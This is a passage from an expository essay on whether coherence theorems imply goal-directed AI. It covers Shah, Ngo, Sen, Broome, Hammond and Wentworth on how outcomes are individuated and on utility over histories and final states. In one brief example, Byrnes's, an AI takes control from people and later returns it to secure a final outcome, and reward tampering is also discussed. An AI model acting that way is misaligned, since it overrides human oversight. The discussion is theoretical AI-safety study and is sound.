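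It is hard to observe the robot making this pattern of choices, because in one run of the world it makes only one of them, and the other histories are then out of reach. If it meets similar buttons tomorrow, tomorrow's histories will include today's press, so they are new outcomes with their own utilities. Restarting the robot from the same point three times would not help, because a policy gives one action for each history. A robot that presses right only in the third case must have received different information in that case, perhaps from a screen that mentioned the coin. That information is also part of the history, so the histories in the third case are no longer A, B, C and D.

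An observer can therefore always explain the robot's behaviour as consistent, even if the robot's preferences are inconsistent. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* similarly argues that coherence is about how an agent's behaviour fits with what goes on inside it.

A critic later objected that Shah's construction works less well if we know everything a system would do, including in circumstances that may never arise. Shah conceded that expected utility maximisation then has some content. This concession seems too generous if the critic meant only the system's policy, because a policy already covers histories that never occur, and Shah's function fits all of it. For behaviour to contradict expected utility maximisation, we also have to treat some situations as the same, for example by deciding that the message on the robot's screen doesn't matter to it.

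Such decisions can be easy for particular systems. The critic's example was an *E. coli* bacterium swimming in search of food, which has to use limited resources efficiently. If we assume it cares how it uses them only because of what they bring, we can predict how it will swim and then check the predictions. Shah agreed, but his target was an argument that AI is dangerous. That argument assumes only that the AI is intelligent, and we can't infer from this what the AI treats as a resource.

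### Ngo on snapshots

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo examines whether requiring the agent to care about world states would avoid this problem. In his example, which works like the pizza loop, an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the agent ranks states and could have stayed where it was, it seems to have wasted $150.

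But the traveller returns slightly older and with a memory of the journey, so they aren't in the same state as before. Strictly speaking, every choice is between new states, so observed choices can't reveal inconsistent preferences over states either. We usually ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, even though the second outcome includes a memory of refusing. The axioms allow an agent to care enormously about that memory, or about the exact timing of rustling leaves.

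Ngo added an even simpler example when he revised the essay. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being inconsistent.

Ngo also argues that restricting utility functions to states would exclude sensible goals. An author might want at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. In any given year there may be no reliable record of who read it before, so no single state settles whether the author has succeeded. Shah suggested the example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo knows of no theorem that requires utility functions to be defined over states, and thinks trajectories are a better model of what people care about. He later lost confidence in his exact definitions of the two kinds of preference,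 but stood by the broad argument.

One commenter tried to defend the argument by counting two histories as the same outcome unless some optimisation process in our world, such as a training procedure, was likely to treat them differently. No such process is likely to distinguish one random pattern of robot twitches from another, so both patterns would count as the same outcome. No utility function could then rank the robot's actual pattern above the other, and Shah's construction would fail.

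This gives the claim some content, but the content comes from the grouping. To group the histories, we need to know what training procedures and other optimisation processes select for. Ngo replied that if we argue from facts about which goals to expect, coherence arguments don't help very much.

### Starting from goals

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, agreed with Shah's main argument but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed otherwise. Kosoy read Yudkowsky as claiming that a goal-directed agent must maximise expected utility, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying such agents. *The Basic AI Drives*, an earlier paper by Steve Omohundro that is often cited in this debate, similarly starts by defining an AI as a system with goals, then argues that such a system will want to express its goals as a utility function.

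If Kosoy is right, we can use the theorem to model an agent we already know has goals. We still need a separate reason to think a given AI will have them. Kosoy's reason is that protecting the world from dangerous AI would take long-term planning, which is goal-directed almost by definition. Kosoy also concedes that we don't learn much from knowing that a goal-directed agent maximises expected utility unless we limit its utility function, and would like researchers to look for better assumptions.

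Shah disputed that reason because he didn't think that being able to plan makes a system goal-directed. He cited Google Maps, which plans routes without trying to gain resources or protect itself. Kosoy answered that Google Maps works only within a model it has been given, whereas a system that built its own sophisticated model of the world would find that resources and survival are useful. Kosoy had also read Shah as arguing that the best way to make AI safe is to build it without goals, and Shah said he certainly didn't believe that now.

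They agreed that the theorem doesn't show that an AI will have goals. Shah said that whatever Yudkowsky meant, readers came away believing it does, and he saw his essay as correcting that impression.

### Does the utility function have to be simple?

We have to know the policy before we can write down Shah's function. The function is as long as the policy and adds no predictions to those we could already make from the policy. The same problem arises in engineering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which considers agents that interfere with the information their reward function receives. In a small game about collecting diamonds, a reward function could prevent this by giving reward only if the agent goes one step up, then right, and then stops. But the paper notes that it would usually be easier to program those moves directly.

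A random policy over histories can also be impossible to store. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about 10⁹⁰ histories of 150 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The author who corrected Shah's construction argued on such grounds that real AI systems can't be at that extreme, and that intelligence still suggests some goal-directedness. Shah answered that a randomly twitching robot is easy to build, but agreed with the broader point that efficiency matters.

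In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez uses simplicity to define goal-directedness. A system seems goal-directed to you if your best way of predicting it is to model it as maximising expected utility. For example, someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its moves by working through its code by hand, but would do better to ask which move they would make if they wanted to win. By contrast, a program that prints "twitch" over and over is enough to predict the twitching robot. A program that modelled the whole world and then chose the action with the highest utility would be much longer and no more accurate.

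Shah replied that this definition is too broad. Many of his relatives can best predict their laptops by imagining that the laptops want something, but they needn't worry about laptops taking over the world. This is a good objection to a definition based on what a particular person finds helpful. It doesn't affect Fernandez's second version, in which a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as maximising expected utility. The length of that program doesn't depend on how much anyone knows about computers, though it depends somewhat on the programming language.

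Another commenter objected that, to check whether a proposed AI fits the definition, we would have to work out how it behaves and compare that with the behaviour of various utility maximisers. If we could do that, we could probably find out directly whether the AI would deceive us.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already worked out a formal version of the idea. They describe a system either as a device, by stating how it responds to its inputs, or as an agent, by stating what it optimises. Both descriptions start with a probability of ½, and Bayes' rule updates these as the system acts:

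P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

A system counts as an agent if describing its goal is simpler than describing its mechanism, so a system with no inner planning can still qualify. One network in the Go program AlphaGo plays well by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "start heating if it's too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting".

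Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions predict each move from the triangle's last move and what is in front of it. In the agent descriptions, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons but may make mistakes. The numbers below are negative logarithms of the probability each description gave to the triangle's moves, so a lower number means a better explanation.

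| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Turns when it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device (92%) |

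The triangle's straight path to the balloon is over 900 times more probable on the agent description. A triangle that wanders slowly towards the blue balloon still counts as an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident.

The result for circles depends on the list of possible goals. Orseau and colleagues allowed only the four balloons as goals, so their method would have classified a triangle that wanted to run in circles as a device. It would also classify Byrnes's customer as a device if we considered only goals about pizza. Orseau and colleagues also describe an ideal version that allows every computable goal and gives shorter descriptions more weight. But a program of fixed length can turn any description of an agent into a description of a device, so the device description can never be much longer than the agent description. They suggest also penalising programs that take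 a long time to run.

This answers Shah's construction only if we assume, as Bales said we must, that some utility functions are more plausible than others. The assumption is reasonable, but it isn't one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Two observers who start with different lists of goals could also disagree about the same triangle.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to reduce the dependence on a short list by sampling goals at random. They compare choosing a policy at random from all possible policies with choosing a random reward function and finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. They rate a policy as more goal-directed the more likely the second method is to produce it, relative to the first. Shah's construction guarantees that every policy is optimal for at least one reward function, but some are optimal for many more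 than others.

Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to tell which method had produced a policy in randomly generated worlds with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was how the policy kept the agent in the same state, which was less common when the policy came from a reward function. They also fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on maths problems, scoring it either on every word fragment or on just one per passage. A classifier could use the models' internal activity to tell which scoring they had been trained with, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. Xu and Rivera treat scoring on one fragment as similar to having a goal that rewards only a few states. The comparison is loose, since the two kinds of training could cause many differences between models that have nothing to do with goals.

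## May the way a result came about count as part of the result?

Shah's construction fits any behaviour because it lets an outcome include the actions that led to it. Long before anyone applied the question to AI, economists and philosophers were arguing over whether to allow this. Many of their examples involve people whose choices look inconsistent until they explain their reasons.

### The polite guest and the reluctant mountaineer

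Suppose a friend offers a guest two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one the guest leaves. Between a big apple and an orange, the guest takes the big apple. Between an orange and a small apple, the guest takes the orange. Between the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells this example of the economist Amartya Sen's and points out the cycle:

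big apple ≻ orange ≻ small apple ≻ big apple.

This has the same structure as the pizza loop, but few people would tell the guest to be ruder to be consistent. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. He distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is only what the person ends up with, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how it came about. The guest ranks comprehensive outcomes, and would enjoy eating the big apple if the friend handed it over but be embarrassed if forced to grab it.

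Sen holds that the guest is still maximising something, but that economists have to give up some of the regularities they usually expect. One of these, known as condition α, is that removing options a person didn't choose shouldn't change their choice. Someone who always leaves the biggest slice of cake for others violates it. They take the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but the small slice if the large one has already gone.

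In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome asked where this sort of redescription would end. His character Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Maurice explains that staying at home looks cowardly if the alternative was a mountain, whereas choosing Rome over a mountain looks cultured. He therefore counts two ways of staying at home, and his ranking becomes transitive:

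home (instead of Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (instead of mountaineering).

The trouble is that the same trick works for everyone. Write H, R and M for the three holidays, and H|R for "home, having turned down Rome". If every option carries a label of this kind, Maurice's choices are

H|R ≻ R|H
R|M ≻ M|R
M|H ≻ H|M

No outcome appears on more than one line. Transitivity applies only when two comparisons share an outcome, so these three comparisons can't violate it, whatever Maurice chooses. With n options there are n(n − 1) labelled outcomes, each appearing in exactly one pairwise choice. The diner in the pizza loop could use the same defence. Broome called this the emptiness problem, and Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, raises it against attempts to save transitivity by describing the objects of preference in finer detail.

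Transitivity would constrain Maurice's preferences only if we could compare H|R with H|M. Nobody can offer him that choice, because someone deciding whether to turn down the mountains can't choose to have turned down Rome instead. Broome suggested two principles that would settle the comparison anyway. The principle of individuation treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The requirement of indifference lets Maurice keep his labels, but he must be indifferent between two labelled outcomes unless there is a rational ground for preferring one. If neither cowardice nor culture is such a ground, the labels make no difference, and Maurice again prefers H to R, R to M and M to H.

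Both principles require someone to judge what is worth caring about. Broome used this against moderate Humeans, who accept any preference that is consistent with the person's other preferences. They are named after David Hume, who wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Broome argued that if moderate Humeans allow Maurice every label he likes, consistency no longer constrains what he chooses, and if they refuse him some labels, they are calling a preference irrational in itself, which their position rules out.

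In *Rational Preference* (1996), James Dreier tried to rescue the moderate position. He suggested asking Maurice whether he cares that the alternative to mountaineering is staying at home. If Maurice hasn't noticed the cycle, or has noticed it and doesn't care, his preferences are irrational. If he does care, he should also prefer staying at home, having turned down Rome, to going mountaineering, even though he will never face that choice.

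Mamou replies with a second traveller, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She loves skiing more than being at home, and Rome more than skiing, but she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. Her cycle seems as reasonable as Maurice's, but she fails the test because she would always rather ski than stay at home. Mamou adds a third traveller, Alanis, who is like Mauricette but passes the test for a reason that doesn't explain her cycle. These cases defeat a test that looks only at Maurice's comparison. They are less damaging to Dreier's original question, since Mauricette could say that she cares whether the alternative to Rome is home. Against a broader test, Mamou argues that people would have to work through a great many impossible choices before anyone could call them rational.

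We also can't answer Dreier's question by watching what an agent chooses, because the answer depends on comparisons that no actual choice can reveal. We have to ask Maurice or know how his mind works. Mamou concludes that standard decision theory assumes its description of a problem already contains everything the agent cares about, and so can't be used to judge whether the description is a good one. The philosopher Philip Pettit had argued in 1991 that the theory starts from attitudes to outcomes without settling when two outcomes are the same, so something outside the theory has to settle that.

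### Risks already run

In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond tries to derive the axioms of expected utility from the idea that only consequences matter. He models a decision as a tree in which every path ends in a consequence. At each branch point, the agent's choice, a chance event with known probabilities, or an unknown fact about the world determines which branch follows. Hammond requires the agent to behave at each branch point as it would if the tree had started there. He also requires that the consequences the agent chooses depend only on which consequences are available, not on the shape of the tree. These requirements imply that the agent has a preference ordering that satisfies independence. If its behaviour also changes continuously with the probabilities, it must maximise expected utility.

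Yudkowsky's game with the switch shows how independence follows. The winner of a coin toss chooses between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million. Suppose a person would take the certain million if simply offered these two prizes. Hammond's rule about starting afresh requires them to take it after winning the toss too. Viewed from before the toss, they have chosen a 50% chance of $1 million over a 45% chance of $5 million. Because the shape of the tree mustn't matter, they must make the same choice if offered those two gambles directly. Most people choose the other way, so they break one of Hammond's rules.

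In 1989, Mark Machina rejected the rule about starting afresh. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) explains that, on his account, a consequentialist keeps only the part of the decision tree that starts at the current choice and applies their original preferences to it. Machina argued that someone who doesn't accept independence has no reason to discard the rest of the tree, and can go on taking into account the risks they have already run.

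Such a person can escape the money pump. Before the toss, they pay a cent to move the switch to the 90% chance of $5 million. After winning, they still ask which setting gives the better gamble as seen from the start, rather than whether a certain million would now be better. The answer hasn't changed, so they leave the switch alone, having paid only for a change they wanted. An agent can therefore violate independence over amounts of money and still avoid this pump, provided it lets the past count.

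Machina's own example is a mother with one treat and two children. She is equally happy for either child to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to one of them. No utility function over who gets the treat can explain this. If u(Abigail) = u(Benjamin), then ½u(Abigail) + ½u(Benjamin) equals the same number, so the coin can't be better. After the toss, the losing child could point out that their mother prefers a toss to handing over the treat. If she snips the tree, and so ignores the toss that has already happened, she has to agree and toss again, and the same will happen after the next toss. The sensible reply is that the child has already had a fair chance.

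A follower of Hammond could describe the consequence as "Benjamin gets the treat after a fair draw", and then the mother maximises expected utility. Hammond thought that consequences should contain everything the decision-maker might care about. But the rule that a tree's shape mustn't matter applies only when two trees lead to the same consequences. If each consequence includes a full description of the tree it came from, no two trees lead to the same consequences, and the rule never applies. The theorem therefore needs a limit on how finely we describe consequences, just as transitivity does in Maurice's case.

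In later work, Hammond also derives completeness, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed. He defines a condition called prerationality and proves that preferences satisfy it exactly when they are complete, transitive and independent, and obey a corresponding rule for events of unknown probability. Hammond has also written that his arguments about trees don't really justify this kind of rationality, but show that anyone with a rival theory should explain how to make a series of decisions as well as a single one.

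### Caring about what didn't happen

The mother cares about a coin toss that took place. People can also care about events that never take place, which a record of the whole history would leave out. In *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, Perea (2025) imagines an argument with a friend called Barbara. You can stay, leave calmly, or leave and slam the door. If you stay, Barbara will either shout at you or answer quietly. You have decided to leave, and you would slam the door only if you believed she would have shouted had you stayed.

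There are four possible histories here, because Barbara responds only if you stay. If you care about what she would have done, you distinguish six outcomes, two for each of your three possible actions. You then count as a consequentialist only if the set of consequences includes what Barbara would have done as well as the actions people actually take. Perea treats this set as personal to each player, since it lists whatever that player thinks important.

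Perea then compares two conditions on a player who cares only about consequences. Under the first, the player's ranking of two strategies depends only on how likely each strategy makes each consequence. Under the second, the ranking follows from a utility function on consequences, which is what game theorists assume when they write a number at the end of every history. The second condition implies the first, but the first doesn't always imply the second. Perea's counterexample is a game with three players who don't fully observe each other's past choices. One player attends only to the probabilities of histories, but the strength of that player's preference for x over y, plus the strength of their preference for y over z, doesn't equal the strength of their preference for x over z. This can't happen if everyone sees all past choices, if the player has only two strategies, or if there are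 only two players and both remember everything, given some further technical conditions. So even assigning a player a utility function over histories can assume slightly more than that the player cares only about how the game goes.

Regret also makes preferences depend on what didn't happen. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) studies agents whose utility depends on what they would have got from the option they turned down. An observer who sees only what they did get may find that their choices are intransitive and violate Sen's condition α.

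A small example shows how. Each of three closed boxes holds one of three sums, with equal and independent chances:

| Box | Possible sums |
|---|---|
| A | $2, $4 or $9 |
| B | $1, $6 or $8 |
| C | $3, $5 or $7 |

Boxes A, B and C each hold $5 on average. Suppose someone choosing between two boxes only wants to get more than the other box would have given them. They choose A over B, B over C and C over A, because in each pair the chosen box holds more money in five cases out of nine. No utility function over sums of money fits this cycle. But all three choices fit a single function whose input is a pair of sums, the one received and the one turned down, and which gives 1 if the first is larger and 0 otherwise.

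A utility function over ordinary histories could still reproduce the behaviour, since the history includes which boxes were on offer. It might assign 1 to taking A when the alternative is B. But that function would leave out the reason for the choice, and we couldn't use it to predict what the person would do with a fourth box.

### Putting the past into the state

If an outcome may include its own past, it seems we could keep talking about final states and simply write the past into them. In mathematics this always works. Let hₜ be a record of everything that has happened up to step t, and replace each state sₜ with the pair (sₜ, hₜ). Each move adds the latest action and state to the record. After the last step n, the record is the whole trajectory τ, so we can turn any history utility u(τ) into a final-state utility:

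Û(sₙ, hₙ) = u(hₙ).

To capture the preference of the pizza customer who enjoys the waiter's trips to the kitchen, it is enough to add a count of those trips to the state. The state becomes (pizza, cents, trips), and the customer wants as many trips as possible. Three swaps now end in (mushroom, 0, 3), and three tips end in (mushroom, 0, 0).

The rewriting adds states to the world. The diner can reach ten combinations of pizza and cents from (mushroom, 3), and adding the counter raises this to 19. A complete record takes more states, because four options at each of the three steps give 4³ = 64 complete histories, or 85 states if we also count the unfinished ones. In general, n states over T steps give up to nᵀ histories from a fixed starting point, even if the actions aren't recorded. Twelve states and thirty steps allow up to about 2 × 10³² histories. Few preferences need a complete record,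 though, and a world with a counter for the first three trips stays small however long the evening lasts. Reinforcement learning researchers use the same method when they add memory to a state so that a reward can depend on the past.

Enlarging states to include a record of the past also weakens the money-pump argument. Ngo's traveller comes home with a memory of the journey, so the traveller ends in a different state and needn't have wasted any money. If states contain a full record, requiring consistent preferences over states is no stricter than requiring them over histories.

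The equation also assumes the record is always right, because we defined it that way. But a physical log of the waiter's trips is open to the tampering that Byrnes described. Suppose one customer values actual trips, another values trips in the log, and either can also add a false trip to the log for free. As before, each trip is worth 2 and each cent is worth 1.

| What the customer does | Actual trips | Trips in the log | Cents spent | Value if actual trips count | Value if logged trips count |
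|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders three swaps | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Writes three false entries | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Having the customer also want the log to be genuine doesn't by itself repair the preference for logged trips. Whether the log is genuine depends on how its entries got there, and to express that as a fact about the final state, we need a second record that the customer can't alter.

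A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that physics might already supply such a record. The laws of physics are at least roughly reversible, so a complete description of every particle at closing time would determine what happened earlier in the evening. A false entry leaves different physical traces from a true one, even if the only differences are in the pen and the waiter's legs. The commenter imagined scoring a final state 0 if it belongs to one of the favoured histories and −1 otherwise. An agent that scored states this way would act as though it cared about histories, but the commenter thought it would merely be play-acting as a different kind of agent.

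This shows that the translation is possible in principle even without a special log. But the ranking would depend on details that no one could ever read, and it could put two final states at opposite ends even if they looked the same to every observer. People who predict what an AI will do from its preferences about the future instead have in mind features someone could recognise, such as the number of paperclips. For features like these, it usually matters that an agent can produce the same result in more than one way.

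### States, worlds and trajectories

Byrnes's essay contrasted preferences over future states with preferences over trajectories, and much of the disagreement was about what to call the second kind. One commenter objected that a trajectory of the whole universe includes the agent's own reasoning, which an agent can't always aim at. Suppose the best trajectory is one in which the AI plays a repeated game by tit-for-tat, a rule that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. An AI that simulates many strategies, finds that tit-for-tat ranks highest and then adopts it is running a much larger program than tit-for-tat, even though it makes the same moves. Byrnes decided that the argument over terminology wasn't worth having, and replaced "preferences over trajectories" with "other kinds of preferences".

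Byrnes kept the distinction itself, which depends on whether the agent cares about anything that happens during a course of action. A consequentialist in his sense can care about more than one later date. For example, it can care about the state of the world in both 3000 AD and 4000 AD, or want diamonds while the stars are shining and paperclips after they burn out. This is broader than the final-state utility U(sₙ), which depends only on the state at a single moment.

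Several critics thought Byrnes had misread Yudkowsky. One said that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that studies AI risk, think of utilities as ranking worlds. A world here means everything that ever happens in a universe. It could be described by its starting state and laws, or as a computer program that contains the agent. Another commenter noted that MIRI's paper on corrigibility defines its utility function over an action, an observation and a second action, which together are the complete history of the paper's small example. Byrnes revised his essay to stop attributing pure consequentialism to Yudkowsky. He still suspects that Yudkowsky would correctly say what a utility function can range over if asked, but that Yudkowsky hasn't applied the answer to his wider thinking about AI risk.

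The critics seem to be right about the formal papers. But utilities over worlds limit behaviour no more than utilities over histories do. The critic who explained the idea of worlds hoped to exclude preferences about the agent's own actions and keep only preferences about how the universe unfolds. This makes no difference in the pizza game. Keeping, tipping and the two swaps each lead to a different next state, so we can work out the actions from any of the 64 possible sequences of states. A robot's twitches are also events in the universe, so to exclude them we would have to leave the robot's body out of the world.

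Byrnes suspected that the critic was really thinking of preferences that don't refer to any particular agent. He regards this as a separate matter from timing, and examples bear him out:

| | Refers to no particular agent | Refers to this agent |
|---|---|---|
| About the state of the world afterwards | There are many paperclips in 3000 AD | I own many paperclips in 3000 AD |
| About what happens along the way | Nobody tells a lie | I don't tell a lie |

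The agents in the top row have a reason to seek resources now if resources would help them get paperclips later, whoever owns the paperclips. The agents in the bottom row may have other uses for resources, but those uses don't come from wanting the world to be in some state afterwards.

The same critic accepted that Yudkowsky's conclusion might look vacuous if any utility function over trajectories were allowed. To restore some content, he added the assumption that simpler utility functions are more likely, because an AI has to store and use its function. He expects a function that gives proper weight to an AI's conduct to be complicated, and asked Byrnes to write one down. This may well be a good reason to doubt that an AI would learn such preferences. But the argument is about which functions an AI can store and use, and it applies equally to functions over states, worlds or trajectories.

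Byrnes's own distinction has the opposite problem, since it has implications for behaviour but its boundary is unclear. One commenter had understood "future" to mean later than now, which would include the waiter's running. The commenter also pointed out that an agent that is part of the world doesn't have neatly separate actions, and doubted that anything could care only about what comes after its actions unless it set events in motion and then switched itself off. The diner who enjoys whatever pizza is on the table at each step has the same preferences wherever we say the course of action ends. But most of the enjoyment comes afterwards if the course of action is only the first order, and all of it comes during the course of action if that is the whole evening.

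Suppose an agent with preferences purely about what comes afterwards is choosing between two plans over the same period. If both plans leave the world in the same condition in every respect the agent cares about, and nothing differs between them from then on, the agent must be indifferent between them. If one plan leaves things even slightly better in those respects, the agent must choose it, whatever happens on the way. Byrnes's example is the difference between wanting people to end up in control and wanting them to remain in control. An AI that wants only the first would take control away from people and give it back later if that made the final result more secure.

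## What does consistency demand of an agent that cares only about the final state?

An agent that cares only about the final state has no reason to choose differently between the same two outcomes just because it reached the choice by a different path. John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) works out what consistency requires of such an agent in a small, fully specified world.

### Working backwards from the end

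Wentworth uses a deterministic MDP, in which the current state and action fix the next state. The agent always knows which state it is in and how much time is left. It chooses an action at each step until a final time T and is rewarded only for the state at T.

Let V(s, T) be the value of ending in state s. Earlier states matter only because of where they can lead:

V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step.

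We can compute these values by backward induction, starting at T and working back one step at a time. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value.

Suppose the kitchen now swaps pizzas for free, so at each of three steps the diner can have onion, pineapple or mushroom, regardless of which pizza is already on the table. If ending with onion is worth 10, pineapple 5 and mushroom 0, every pizza is worth 10 before the third choice, because the diner can still ask for onion. The diner can choose any pizza at the first two steps but must choose onion at the third.

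Wentworth proves the theorem by reasoning backward from a policy to the values that could explain it. One example is a diner who always keeps the pizza they have. If they start with onion, they end with onion, although they could have had pineapple or mushroom. So if the policy is optimal, onion is at least as good as the other two. The same reasoning applies when they start with pineapple or mushroom, so each pizza must be at least as good as the others. The policy is therefore optimal only under a final-state utility that ranks all three pizzas equally, and under that utility every policy is optimal.

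The general proof uses cases where a policy makes opposite choices between the same two options. Suppose that at time t − 1 the agent could move to either A or B from each of two states, and the policy moves to A from one and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, V(A, t) must be at least V(B, t), and V(B, t) must be at least V(A, t), so they are equal. Optimality also means that following the policy from A to the end leads to a final state worth exactly V(A, t), and following it from B leads to one worth exactly V(B, t). The two final states must therefore be equally good.

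If a policy's choices force X to be as good as Y, and Y to be as good as Z, then X must be as good as Z. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only when all final states are equally good, and that these are exactly the policies whose contradictions link every final state to every other through such chains.

To justify the word "exactly", Wentworth also has to show that any other policy is optimal for some more interesting set of values. He groups final states that must have equal value, then numbers the groups so that the policy always chooses a higher number over a lower one. This works only if the choices between groups never form a cycle. So we have to count a cycle as a contradiction too, even if the agent never reverses its choice between any two options. For example, a diner might pick onion over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom, and mushroom over onion.

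The result also holds approximately for an imperfect agent. If the diner who always keeps their pizza comes within 1 point of the best possible outcome, whichever pizza they start with, then no two pizzas can differ in value by more than 1 point.

### An agent that leaves things alone

A house-sitter who leaves every house as they found it behaves much like this diner. In one house the sofa faces the window, in another it faces the wall, and the house-sitter moves neither. No ranking of furniture arrangements explains this, but nobody would find the house-sitter confused. They want the last state to match the first, whatever the first was:

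N(τ) = 0 if sₙ = s₀, and −1 otherwise.

This depends on how the house looked at the start, so it isn't a final-state utility. A policy can therefore fail Wentworth's test because the agent prefers not to interfere, and many people would like an AI to have some preference of that kind.

The theorem applies to the whole policy. A single evening wouldn't be enough to show the contradiction, since a diner who starts with mushroom and keeps it might just prefer mushroom.

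Wentworth points out that his proof mentions no trades and no adversary, so it avoids the complaint that nobody will really try to money-pump an AI. This is a real advantage over the pizza loop. But the theorem doesn't condemn the original loop, in which each swap cost a cent. Here is how two policies fare with and without the charge:

| Policy | If swaps are free | If each swap costs a cent |
|---|---|---|
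| Always keep the pizza | Optimal only if all final states are equally good | Optimal for a diner who wants as many cents as possible |
| Always swap, going round the three kinds | Optimal only if all final states are equally good | Optimal for a diner who wants as few cents as possible |

When swaps cost money, the diner can't return to a state with more money, and this removes many of the choices that could have contradicted each other. We still have to assume that the diner likes money before we can call the paid loop a mistake.

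### Rewards before the end

The result depends entirely on the assumption that nothing earns a reward before the end. Suppose onion is still worth 10 at the end and mushroom 0, but the diner also gets 11 points each time they keep a pizza. A swap gives up 11 points now and can gain at most 10 later, so always keeping the pizza is optimal. We can make any policy optimal in the same way, by rewarding what it does at each step with more points than the final state could be worth. This is Shah's construction with a reward for the final state added.

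Wentworth thinks that people who object that anything can be a utility maximiser have usually misunderstood the claim. On his account, coherence is about whether a system maximises utility over some particular things, and it constrains the system's choices when those things are far away in time from the decision. He compares this constraint to the one on an electric field in a vacuum. The right arrangement of charges can produce any field, so we can't rule out a field if we know nothing about the charges. In a vacuum, the possible fields are much more limited. Similarly, an agent's choices are constrained at the times when nothing it cares about is happening.

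The agent could also care about a few dates before the final one, and the theorem would still constrain its choices in the long stretches between them. But a policy that is inconsistent about distant results can count as a maximiser only if nearby rewards dominate its choices.

### Values that must agree with their neighbours

Earlier in 2024, Wentworth made a companion argument in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, which starts from a common programming technique. A program that computes the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, runs much faster if it stores its earlier answers in a cache. If three neighbouring entries in the cache are 3, 5 and 11, we can tell that at least one of them is wrong without checking the rest of the cache, because 3 + 5 is 8.

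An agent can store values in the same way. In Wentworth's example, a player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. On each turn, the player picks one of four operations:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1

An operation that would take the number out of range does nothing. Only the last number scores. From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the stored values must satisfy

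V(23, 5) = max{V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(22, 6), V(70, 6)}.

Equations of this form are called Bellman equations. This one doesn't include the scores for final numbers, so the value of 23 at turn 5 has to equal the highest value among those four neighbours whether the player wants a large number, a small one or the number 41. The equations depend on the rules of the game, and the player's goal directly sets only the values at the last turn. If every equation holds, a player who always moves to the neighbour with the highest value will get the best possible final score.

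Wentworth suggests that people's stored values often fail this check. Someone might come to value broccoli because a friend said it was healthy, and valuing it may well serve their goals. They might also come to value spreading some idea because the idea includes the claim that spreading it is important, and that value could have no connection to anything they already wanted.

According to Wentworth, a system whose values don't satisfy the equations doesn't maximise any utility function over final states. This is slightly too strong as a claim about the system's behaviour. If we added 100 to every value stored for turn 6, the equation for turn 5 would fail, but the player would make all the same moves, since the options would still be ranked in the same order.

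He deals with this by dropping the assumption that the agent stores values and asking whether any set of values that satisfies the equations would fit its policy. His example is a system that swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. The answer depends on how we treat ties. If an agent must choose at random between options of equal value, a system that always makes these swaps can't be indifferent, so no values fit. If an agent can settle ties however it likes, a set of values fits only if it ranks the three foods equally. The system could still care about other things, but with enough loops like this it would have nothing left to care about.

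If we allow a reward for every move, the check can't rule out any table of values. The equations will always hold if we set the reward for each move to the value of the state it leaves minus the value of the state it enters.

Wentworth ends by contrasting long-term planning with the behaviour of a rock, which we can always describe as maximising some short-term utility. Byrnes commented that this leaves out many agents in between. His example was Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also to act with honour and integrity all the time. Bob plans for the future, but we can't work out what he will do from those plans alone.

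### Worlds where no two paths meet

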